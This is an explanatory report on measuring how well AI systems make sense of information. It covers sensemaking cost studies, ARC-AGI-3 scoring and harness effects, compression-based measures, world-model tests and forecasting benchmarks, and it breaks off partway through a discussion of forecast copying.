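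Sieck and colleagues gave twelve Army information specialists, six experts and six novices, a series of 11 to 17 situation reports to read one at a time. The reports drew on real incidents in Bosnia, and some were irrelevant. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp led to cholera, which refugees carried to a second camp. All the participants looked for connections, even among the irrelevant reports. In two hours the experts generally got through one scenario and the novices two, because the experts had more to say. Counting reports per hour would have scored the novices about twice as high. In later parts of the project, experts were much more likely to ask good questions about evidence that didn't fit.

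The web page *Sensemaking* summarises Pirolli and Card's (2005) study of intelligence analysts. In their account, analysts work in nested loops, searching for and filtering documents while also building an explanation and checking it against what they have collected. The page adds that major insights rarely come during detailed analysis but usually depend on it.

### The cost of making sense

*The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) is the most useful source for measurement because it accounts for the effort each step takes. It defines sense-making as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer a task's questions. A representation can be a table with chosen columns, for example. People choose one, fill it in, and notice the data that don't fit and the parts of the structure that stay empty, which the paper calls residue. They then change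 the representation, usually so that later steps take less effort.

Their main case is a Xerox team that began designing a general training course on laser printers in 1989. The team had to compare 21 printers, each documented in 300 to 6,000 pages. It went through four versions of the form it used to describe a printer. The first had no set places for components or faults, so people were unlikely to record them in the same way. The third let parts contain other parts, but two people could still reasonably describe the same printer differently. The fourth fixed this, and a program could then group similar parts across all the printers. With the time this saved, the team compared two to three times as many properties as before.

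total cost = finding a representation + finding the data + encoding the data + doing the task

Extracting and encoding data took over 75% of the Xerox team's time. At exactly 75%, doing this work twice as fast would have made the whole project 1.6 times as fast, and doing it instantly would have made it four times as fast. Looking up documents is only part of that work, so Russell and colleagues warn that faster retrieval alone may help very little. A longer draft, Russell and Stefik's *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (1993), calls everything beyond retrieval "the other 90%" of information work.

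### An analyst with 200 reports

Suppose an analyst has 200 conflicting reports about illness in several refugee camps, and reading them all takes 20 hours. One approach is to reread the pile for every new question. The other is to spend 10 hours working out a table with columns for camp, date, source and claim, and another 10 filling it in while reading. After that, each question takes an hour. These hours are invented, but they show how the costs behave:

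| Hours needed to answer | 1 question | 3 questions | 10 questions | 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reread every time | 20 | 60 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Reread, twice as fast | 10 | 30 | 100 | 500 |
| Build a table | 41 | 43 | 50 | 90 |
| Build a table, read twice as fast | 31 | 33 | 40 | 80 |

Reading twice as fast halves the effort of one part of the work. This helps more than the table if the analyst has only a few questions, but the table reduces the effort of every later question and is far ahead by the fiftieth. Russell and colleagues describe a similar crossover, where working by hand is better under short deadlines and setting up a computer-based method is better when there is more time.

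The way the reports are organised also determines how the work grows with their number. Russell and Stefik treat this growth as a basic question about any step. If the analyst compares every pair of reports to find contradictions, 200 reports require 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 comparisons. If the table sorts them into 40 groups of five, each about one camp in one week, and the analyst compares reports only within groups, each group requires 10 comparisons, for a total of 400. With 400 reports in groups of the same size, the full comparison takes 79,800 and the grouped one 800. Reading faster shortens each comparison but doesn't reduce their number.

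Grouping can also hide things. Suppose the cholera reports from one camp mention no local cause. This residue might lead the analyst to add a column for where the patients lived before. If most came from a camp with broken sewers, the new column explains the outbreak and makes it easy to ask which camp is at risk next.

Speed and sense-making are still connected, because time saved on one step can be used for another. With software, the Xerox designers tried about ten times as many orderings of their topics as in earlier courses, and they saw some improvement in the final design. Cheaper computation can therefore support a search for better representations, but how much it helps depends on the task.

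### A formal definition

All these accounts involve a person with a task. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, define sense-making without either. A system receives a sequence of sensor readings and constructs a theory, which consists of objects and their properties, starting conditions, rules of change, and constraints. Running the theory from its starting conditions produces a series of states, called its trace. As *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) puts it, the theory makes sense of the sequence if the trace covers the readings and the theory is unified. Unity has four conditions:

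- Chains of relations connect all the objects.
- Constraints connect the concepts. For example, a lamp can't be both on and off.
- Each state satisfies all the constraints.
- Each state follows from the one before by the causal rules.

Suppose two lamps flash alternately. One theory has each lamp switch itself on or off every second. This reproduces the flashing, but the theory isn't unified if it contains no relation between the lamps. Another theory reproduces the same flashing by placing the lamps side by side and having each copy what the other did a second earlier. If both lamps started on, they would flash together under the first theory but stay on under the second. The readings so far fit both theories, so preferring the unified one is a bet that it will hold in new cases.

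Evans and colleagues have some evidence for the bet. Their program, the Apperception Engine, predicted later readings, worked out earlier ones and filled in missing ones. Its accuracy fell noticeably when they switched off any one of the four conditions. On sequences of under 300 bits it did much better than the neural networks they compared it with, though that result is now dated. They regard successful prediction as a sign that a system has made sense of its input, but they think making sense of it also requires an underlying theory.

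This definition is hard to apply to language models. The Engine writes its theories as rules that people can read, but a language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, so nobody can check directly whether its theory is unified. Testers can ask the model to write out its theory, but its predictions may not come from what it writes. Conflicting reports are also a problem, because no consistent theory can match them all. Evans and colleagues extended their system to handle noisy readings, but an analyst also has to decide which sources to doubt.

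### Three meanings of "better"

People who say that a system has become better at making sense of information may mean that it produces the same account from fewer resources, that it produces a truer or more general account from the same information, or that the people who use it make better decisions. Each claim needs a different test:

| Improvement | What testers hold fixed | What they measure |
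|---|---|---|
| Cheaper account | The reports and the quality of the account | Hours, money or compute |
| Truer or more general account | The reports and the budget | Accuracy on withheld facts or new cases |
| Better decisions | The decision, the time allowed and the users' skill | Results with and without the system |

The three can improve separately. A program that writes the same summary of the camp reports for a tenth of the price is cheaper, but it still misses the link between the camps if the old summary did. A program that finds the link gives a truer account, but that won't change any decisions if the official in charge doesn't read it. A one-page version might lead to better decisions even though it contains less. Falling prices for a fixed benchmark score, the best-documented trend in AI software, are evidence only of cheaper accounts.

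### What a measure would need

To show a trend in any of these, as transistor counts did for chips, a measure first has to count the resources used. People can almost always improve an account by spending longer on it, so a better score may only reflect more time. The count should include the time of people who frame the question and check the result. A curve of quality against resources is better than a single point, because which of two methods does better can change as resources increase.

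The units also have to give a meaningful rate of change, which percentage scores don't. Russell and colleagues measured the Xerox team's gain by the number of common teaching elements that went into the general course, which suits that project but not an intelligence analyst's work. The cost of reaching a fixed quality is easier to compare over time, but someone has to define the quality and check that it stays the same.

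The measure must also not reach a ceiling within a few years. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to avoid this by rating questions instead of counting correct answers. They wrote 18 scales, for logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and other demands, and had a language model rate how much of each a question requires. The scales have no upper limit in principle, though the current version groups level 5 and above together. Zhou and colleagues also point out that test designers can make a question harder without requiring more ability, for instance by asking for ten simple additions and accepting the answer only if all ten are right. Raising the number of reports from 200 to 2,000 could have the same effect, testing how well a system handles length more than how well it explains what it reads.

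A model may also recall the answer instead of working it out, for example if the reports describe a famous outbreak. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks. The recurring problems it lists include test material that leaks into training data and developers who game the results. Zhou and colleagues rate how unusual each question is, so that testers can see whether a model does well mainly on familiar material. Testers could also use reports on events that happened after the model's training ended, or invented reports, although these contain only the patterns their author thought of.

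### Agreement with independent evidence

Finally, a measure has to agree with other evidence of the same ability, and agree less with evidence of different abilities. Social scientists call these convergent and discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked both for 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, then compared how similar the model rankings were across benchmarks.

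Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks of the same kind agreed with each other. Desai and colleagues also examined individual answers on pairs of benchmarks. They fitted one statistical model that gives each AI system a single ability across both benchmarks and another that gives it a separate ability on each. Separate abilities improved predictions of held-out answers by 0.011 AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Reasoning and knowledge were therefore no easier to tell apart than two tests of reasoning. The method can find differences where they exist, since the gain was 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusal of harmful requests and the other tested wrongful refusal of harmless ones.

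A new sense-making benchmark could easily have the same problem and rank models just as a general knowledge test does. But similar rankings don't prove that two abilities are the same. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 tasks and found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while writing out reasoning steps improved logical and quantitative reasoning. Developers tend to improve knowledge and reasoning together, which would make them look like one ability in a ranking. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may drive results on many benchmarks, but they didn't remove its effect.

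Two benchmarks also agreed more if they shared a scoring format (a coefficient of 0.275) than if they claimed to measure the same thing (0.138). The format effect was strongest where another language model graded free-form answers. This is a serious problem for measuring sense-making, because written accounts are the natural thing to test and a language model is the cheapest way to grade them. A good test would therefore measure sense-making in at least two ways, such as a graded account and predictions of later events, and measure other abilities in the same formats. Desai and colleagues left out tests that need human graders or more than one exchange, so their study doesn't cover the long tasks that most resemble an analyst's work.

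Predicting performance on new tasks is a stricter check. Zhou and colleagues compare a profile of a model's abilities with the demands of a question. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail because it falls short on the second scale. They predicted performance on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks more accurately than methods that don't use such ratings. None of the 18 scales is for sense-making itself, but testers could use the method to find which demands a sense-making task combines.

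Researchers have not agreed on a measure that meets these requirements, or on a common unit of quality. Without such a unit, nobody can say that sense-making doubles every so many months.

### Whether machines make sense of anything

Some researchers would object to this project because they see sense-making as something people do, with machines only assisting. In the Xerox case, the program grouped the parts, but people decided what the course was for and what the form should record. Russell and colleagues note that establishing the goals of the task is part of the job, and a benchmark that supplies the question doesn't test that part. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) goes further and argues that models, people and institutions create meaning together, so a static test of an isolated model misses how it happens. In one of her examples, a 2022 Google model gave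 diverging answers to slightly reworded questions about family. That is a good reason to vary the wording of a test, but the example concerns values and an old model, and it doesn't show that nobody can score a machine's account of a set of reports.

The division of labour in 1989 also reflects what computers could do then. A current model can propose the columns of a table, fill it in and change it when reports don't fit, and Evans's definition doesn't require a person. The disagreement is partly about whether an account that nobody uses counts as sense. Testers don't have to settle that question to measure the cost or truth of an account, since they can score it whoever produced it. To measure whether it leads to better decisions, they need people in the test, and the results will depend on who those people are. If experts already notice the evidence that doesn't fit, a tool that points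 it out will help novices more.

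## Measuring how efficiently a system learns and models its data

Some existing measures can score a system without anyone grading a written account. One is how much experience the system needs to master something new. Measures based on compression score how briefly it can describe its data, and other tests compare its internal model of the world with the real one. Researchers could repeat any of these every year, so each might yield a trend to compare with those for chips.

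### Skill per unit of experience

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Suppose two programs play a card game equally well, but one practised for 20 games and the other for 20,000. A test of skill would score them equally, but under Chollet's definition the program that needed 20 games would be more intelligent.

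He reasons that developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or practice, and the resulting program may be useless at everything else. A test therefore has to control for what the system knew at the start and how much it practised. It also has to consider how far the test differs from the practice, because repeating a familiar situation takes no generalization. Finally, a measure needs a stated range of tasks. Chollet argues for comparing general AI with people, starting from similar basic knowledge. Roughly,

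intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Chollet's formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can find that length, so testers need a substitute for every term.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, expresses doubt that intelligence reduces entirely to learning efficiency, though it accepts that learning efficiency is one sign of intelligence. This objection matters less here, because working out an unfamiliar situation from a few observations is a large part of sense-making, whether or not we call it intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that tests built on the definition may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

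### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

Chollet's own tests began with ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The puzzles were meant to need almost no prior knowledge, but a developer can train a model on millions of similar ones. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours without being given it, so its training data probably included a lot of this material. Nobody outside Google could say how much of that experience to count when measuring how efficiently the model learns.

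ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The designers leave out words, numbers and familiar objects, and they reject a game if random play beats a level more than once in 10,000 tries.

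Every move counts as an action, but reasoning and tool use between moves don't. If people need h actions for a level and the AI system needs a, then

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Needing ten times as many actions as people earns 1%. A game's score is the average of its level scores, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a system finishes three of five levels, matching people on the first, taking twice as many actions on the second and three times as many on the third. Its level scores are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, and its game score is

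(1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/9) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 12%

although it has finished more than half the levels.

Ten members of the public tried each game. h is the median action count of those who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten finished each one. An ordinary person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

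*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but action efficiency counts only experience inside the game, while Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge against the system. The designers try to make prior knowledge useless instead of measuring it. That may work for new kinds of game, but it becomes less reliable as developers train on similar ones.

### One model, two scores

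When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Scores then rose so fast that differences between test setups soon became as interesting as differences between models.

ARC Prize deliberately used the same plain harness (the software around a model in a test) for every company. OpenAI noticed that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see only its recent moves and short notes on them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

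ARC Prize now publishes scores for both its Standard harness and a Provider Adapter, which lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% and 99.9%, respectively, for the same model. The scores below are for private games. The later ones come from ARC Prize's results table, which runs to November 2026, and from a news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

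| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

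Astra with its reasoning switched off scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. For these games, retaining earlier reasoning mattered more than increasing reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

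Both the Standard harness and the adapter affect a model's score. A model needs some software to play at all, and a plain harness suits models that write good visible notes better than models trained to rely on hidden reasoning. Fable 5.2 leads with one harness and GPT-6.2 Astra with the other, so the ranking depends on the harness. The test measures a model together with its memory, much as a test of a person who could keep only written notes between moves would measure note-taking as well as reasoning.

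A harness can also contain human knowledge about the games. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but stayed at 0% on a third. The adapter contains no such advice, so its scores are better evidence about the model. A trend should still use one harness throughout, or part of it will reflect improvements in the harness.

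### Why the scores give no yearly rate

From March to September, the best Standard score rose 125-fold, or seven doublings in under six months. That growth is not a sound basis for extrapolation, and *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't give a yearly rate. An uncompleted level scores zero, and ARC Prize stops a run once it has used five times the human number of actions, so a system that needs six times as many gets the same score as one that would never finish. The score also ignores any efficiency beyond 1.15 times the human level. The test can therefore measure only a 5.75-fold range of efficiency, about two and a half doublings, which chips on Moore's 1975 schedule would cover in five years.

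The underlying action counts don't have these limits. Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But the counts may not show a steady trend either. Leading models either fail to work out a game or play it about as efficiently as people, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they solved. Models have improved mainly in the share of games they work out.

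Cost might give a better rate. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra needed less experience than people but far more money. Tracking the price of, say, a 60% score on fresh games would give a yearly rate of decline like those *The Price of Progress* computed for other benchmarks. This would require new games of the same difficulty, since leading models have almost saturated the present ones. Outside researchers can't easily do this themselves, because ARC Prize releases only 25 of its games for general research. *Schema* (2026), for example, had to test its system on those public games.

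The games are also much simpler than most sense-making. Their rules are fixed and consistent, so a player never has to decide which of two sources to doubt. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both come close to a perfect score, yet neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) also points out that playing efficiently, or even making the same moves as people, doesn't show that a system formed the same abstractions or revised the same hypotheses. Testing that would mean changing the evidence, for instance by altering a game's rules halfway through, and seeing whether the reasoning changes too.

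### Describing data briefly

Good prediction makes short descriptions possible. If a sender and a receiver have the same predictor, they can use its predictions to encode each symbol in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave that symbol. Expected symbols therefore take fewer bits than surprising ones.

A predictor that treats A and B as equally likely needs one bit for each letter of ABABABAB, or 8 bits in all. A predictor that has learned the alternation and gives a 90% probability to a change of letter needs one bit for the first letter and −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits for each of the other seven, about 2.1 bits in all. If the pattern broke once, it would need 3.3 bits for the unexpected letter. A language model's loss is the same quantity in different units, and a loss of 0.69 equals one bit per token.

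So far the predictor itself has come free. The minimum description length principle charges for it as well:

total length = length of the theory + length of the data given the theory

Suppose the sequence has 1,000 letters and ten of them break the pattern. Spelling it out takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that stating the rule takes 50 bits. Stating how many letters break it takes another 10 or so, and identifying them takes 78, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten places out of 1,000. The total is about 138 bits. For a sequence of only 20 letters, the rule would be longer than the 20 bits it replaces, so under the principle it is unsupported. A theory that lists the data also fails, because it saves no bits. The ten exceptions resemble what Russell and colleagues call residue, and under the principle, changing the theory to absorb them is worthwhile if it lengthens the theory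 by fewer bits than it saves in describing the exceptions.

Counting the length of the theory is awkward when the theory is a neural network. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take 1.1 trillion bits. Spread over the 1.4 trillion tokens it trained on, that is only 0.8 bits per token. If the same model were used to encode an analyst's 200 reports, its parameters would be hundreds of thousands of times longer than the reports.

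The sender doesn't have to send the parameters if both sides start with the same untrained network and train it on each passage after it is sent. Each passage then takes as many bits as the network needs to encode it before training on it. Suppose two networks start at 15 bits per token and drop to 3, one after 1,000 tokens and the other after 100,000. The first uses 12,000 extra bits and the second uses 1.2 million. Measured this way, description length favors networks that learn from little data, much as Chollet's definition does, and it doesn't require a game or a human baseline.

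Compression also has the strongest case for a yearly rate. A given loss corresponds to a given description length, so Ho and colleagues' rate of about 3× a year up to 2023 is a rate of progress in compression. The rate is measured in compute, so it can be compared directly with a hardware trend. It doesn't count the size of the model or the text the model learned from, and counting them might change it considerably.

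### Usable information and epiplexity

Ordinary information theory doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. Suppose an official needs to know which of four camps has cholera and thinks each is equally likely, so they have 2 bits of uncertainty. A report that names the camp removes both bits. If the report is in a cipher the official can't break, it removes none, although someone with unlimited computing power could work out the answer from it.

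Usable information counts only what a particular class of readers can get:

usable information = bits needed without the report − bits needed with it

where each term assumes the best prediction that readers of that class can make. The plain report contains 2 usable bits and the coded one contains none. By deciphering it, a clerk creates 2 usable bits without adding any facts, which in the ordinary theory is impossible. An analyst who turns 200 reports into a table does something similar for an official with ten minutes to spare. This makes usable information a natural unit for the part of sense-making that consists of rearranging what people already have.

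*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) adds a distinction between structure and noise. It defines epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, as the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. This is roughly the length of the theory in the shortest two-part description that such an observer could find and use. In the example of 1,000 letters, epiplexity would be the 50 bits of the rule, and the other 88 bits would count as noise. Repetitive code has little structure or noise, while a page of random characters has a lot of noise but almost no structure. Data that looks random to one observer can look structured to another with more computing power.

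The definition helps explain why self-play and synthetic data teach models useful things, even though a program can't add information, in the ordinary sense, to its own input. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a simulator that produces imaginary market crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices has to learn the rules behind them, so the data have a lot of structure for it to learn. If the developers also give it the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same prices can fall to almost nothing.

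Epiplexity rises when the data have more structure as well as when the observer is more capable, so a higher figure isn't always better. To calculate a yearly rate of progress, researchers would have to fix a collection of data and measure how much compute each year's methods need to extract a given amount of structure from it. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity but don't track it over time, so this work would have to start by rerunning old methods on the same data.

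### What compression misses

Description length counts every bit equally, even though some bits matter more to the people who use an account. In the camp reports, knowing that the patients came from a camp with broken sewers might save a predictor 20 or 30 bits out of a million. Learning the reports' standard layout would save far more but explain nothing about the outbreak. Epiplexity has the same limit, since Finzi and colleagues measure structure whether or not it matters for a particular task.

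Compression also rewards predicting what the reports contain, which can differ from what happened. If one source always doubles the number of sick people, a good compressor learns to expect doubled numbers, whether or not it has worked out the true ones. When the data are consistent and come from an accurate instrument, predicting them is nearly the same as predicting what happened, but an analyst's job is often to work out how the reports differ from what happened.

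A model also needs fewer bits to encode a text if it has already learned the dates and names in it, and this saving looks the same as one from better reasoning. Testing on invented or recent reports only partly solves the problem, because the model still uses its general knowledge. A good compression score is therefore best read as evidence that a system has found some regularity, and a separate test is needed to find out which one.

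### The map inside the network

Astra wrote notes on each game in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next, so ARC Prize could see part of its account of the game. But most of what a network has learned stays in its parameters, so researchers have looked for indirect ways to check whether it has learned the right thing.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) used a case in which they knew the right answer. They trained networks from scratch to predict the next turn in Manhattan taxi rides, each given as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. They then tried to reconstruct the street map implied by a network's own routes. Their method favored the network, adding a nonexistent street only when a route couldn't be explained without one. The resulting map was still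 incoherent, with streets running in physically impossible directions.

The network's errors weren't just random slips in an otherwise correct map. Vafa and colleagues corrupted routes from the true map until they contained errors at the same rate as the network's, then rebuilt a map from them. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan than the one rebuilt from the network's routes.

Such failures are easy to miss because predicting a legal next turn is an undemanding test. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which reuses the taxi data to test a different training method, also scores whether a network can tell two situations apart. Suppose a taxi can go north, east or south at one corner, and north, east or west at another. A network allows all three legal turns at the first corner but only north at the second. It passes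 the simple test because every turn it allows is legal. Of the two turns it allows only at the first corner, south and east, it is right that south is legal only there but wrong about east, so its distinction precision is one half. Two turns are legal at only one corner, south and west, and the network identifies only south, so its distinction recall is also one half.

Vafa and others have since studied planetary orbits, a harder case because the right answer is a law rather than a map. They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' paths well. They then gave it a small amount of data on a related task, such as predicting the forces on the planets, to see what it would generalize from. It didn't apply Newton's law, and seemed to rely on rules of thumb that worked only for the task at hand. This design tests how well a system learns something new from little data,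 so it comes close to Chollet's idea of intelligence. But the failure to transfer doesn't prove that the network contained no trace of the law, because the retraining might not have drawn on it.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) shows that this kind of doubt is serious. It found a highly faithful map of Manhattan inside a taxi network trained on random walks through the streets. Changing the map's internal representation changed the routes, so the network was using it. The fault may instead lie in the mechanisms that track the taxi's position on the map and choose its next turn. A rebuilt map can't distinguish a bad internal map from faulty mechanisms for using a good one, because it depends on the output of the whole system. This result covers a network trained on random walks, and one trained on ordinary journeys might have a worse internal map.

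The dispute is useful for sense-making because an account can be right and still fail to guide anyone. An analyst might have an accurate table of the camp reports and look up the wrong row. Detecting a good map combined with bad navigation requires testing both the map and the routes. The routes matter more to people who rely on the system, especially when circumstances change, as when a street closes and a driver who understands the map could find a way round it.

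These tests could yield a yearly rate of progress, but they would need a different unit. Distinction precision and recall are percentages that stop at 100%, and the taxi studies compare networks and training methods, not years. Researchers could instead measure how many taxi rides, or how much compute, each year's best method needs to reach 90% on both measures. That would give a halving time, like the figures for algorithmic progress. But it would apply to Manhattan, or to another world whose true structure the testers already know, while people usually want help making sense of situations whose structure nobody knows.

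## Measuring synthesis, prediction and human understanding

Testers can also judge a system only by its results, regardless of how it learns or stores information. For the refugee camp reports, the result might be an answer that combines several reports, a forecast of where cholera will appear next, or a better decision by the official in charge.

### Questions that need several sources

Many question-answering tests are poor guides to synthesis, because a single passage often contains the answer. In 2024 Edge and colleagues tried to go further with GraphRAG, a system for answering questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are. It uses a language model to extract people, places and claims from the documents and link them into a network, then summarises each cluster. Its results are now dated, but the problem of how to score such answers remains. An overview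 of main themes has no single right answer, so Edge and colleagues had a language model compare answers in pairs. Such a judge can rate a fuller answer above a more accurate one, and unrelated benchmarks already look alike when they share a scoring format.

In *iAGENTBENCH*, Dammu, Roosta and colleagues (2026) kept the network but replaced the overviews with short answers that are right or wrong. They pick topics with heavy news coverage and run an ordinary web search on each. A language model turns the pages into a network of claims, and a clustering program divides the network into themes. Claims that link themes are called connectors. A model then writes a one-sentence question that should need findings from at least two themes and a connector between them.

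Suppose the topic were the refugee camps. One theme might be the broken sewers in one camp and another the cholera in a second camp, linked by refugees moving between them. A suitable question would be which breakdown led to the outbreak in the second camp. Someone who had read only about the second camp couldn't answer it.

Three language models check that the evidence for each question supports one best answer, and that the question becomes unanswerable or ambiguous if either theme or the connector is missing. A majority must approve, and any one model can reject a question if it lacks evidence, has more than one possible answer, or is trivia. The filter is strict, but models also built the network and wrote the questions, so a mistake they all tend to make could get through. The filter also excludes questions that depend on interpretation, even though analysts constantly have to interpret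 conflicting reports.

Dammu and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on 500 questions. Each model answered with no search, then with the first page of search results, then with Reflexion, a procedure in which it reviews its own attempt and tries again.

| Model | No search | Search | Search and self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48.6% | 63.8% | 56.4% |
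| Gemma 3 27B | 43.2% | 59.2% | 57.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 53.2% | 62.8% |

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, search raised the same models' scores from 9–24% to 66–74%. Search helped much less on iAgentBench, and Dammu and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble combining evidence as well as finding it. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because some wrong answers may come from pages that the search missed. Giving each model exactly the documents behind a question would separate the two problems, and Dammu and colleagues publish the records needed to do this.

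Claude's 58% without any search is also a reason for caution, because either its training data covered the events or the answers could often be guessed from the questions. With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so self-review may have made no real difference to Claude or Gemma. It probably did hurt Mistral, whose score fell by more than seven points.

Real-world synthesis also involves getting information from people. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of working out employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts may be spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and the memories of former employees, and some may conflict or be confidential. Only 118 of 522 prominent benchmarks are presented as testing any organisational condition of this sort. When they include scattered information,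 the task is usually to reconcile documents.

### Why forecasting is a good test

Forecasts are easier to score than summaries because events eventually show whether they were right. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) and Epoch AI both point out that nobody knows the answer when the system replies, so it can't have been in the training data. A forecaster also has to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, much as an analyst does. Tests on past events are weaker because a search may turn up a page written after the event.

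The usual measure is the Brier score, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If events of this kind happen 70% of the time, the forecaster averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who always says 50% averages 0.25, and someone who always says 95% averages 0.27, so an overconfident forecaster can score worse than one who knows nothing about the events.

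### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 250 questions generated from databases, such as whether an economic series will rise, and 250 taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The human benchmark comes from 39 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) who answered one round in July 2024.

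*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, used a trend line to project that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had a Brier score of 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later had 0.102. The superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead, a gap that would close in a little over a year at an improvement of 0.015 a year.

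Developers had claimed a tie with superforecasters even earlier, in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the start-up Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, so a difference of that size would be unremarkable if the two were equally accurate, though this doesn't prove that they are. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

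Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the institute accepts its main point. The institute says the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

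A more technical objection concerns copying. Entrants on market questions see the market's own probability from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, compares each entry with that price. The leaderboard scores market questions roughly as

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

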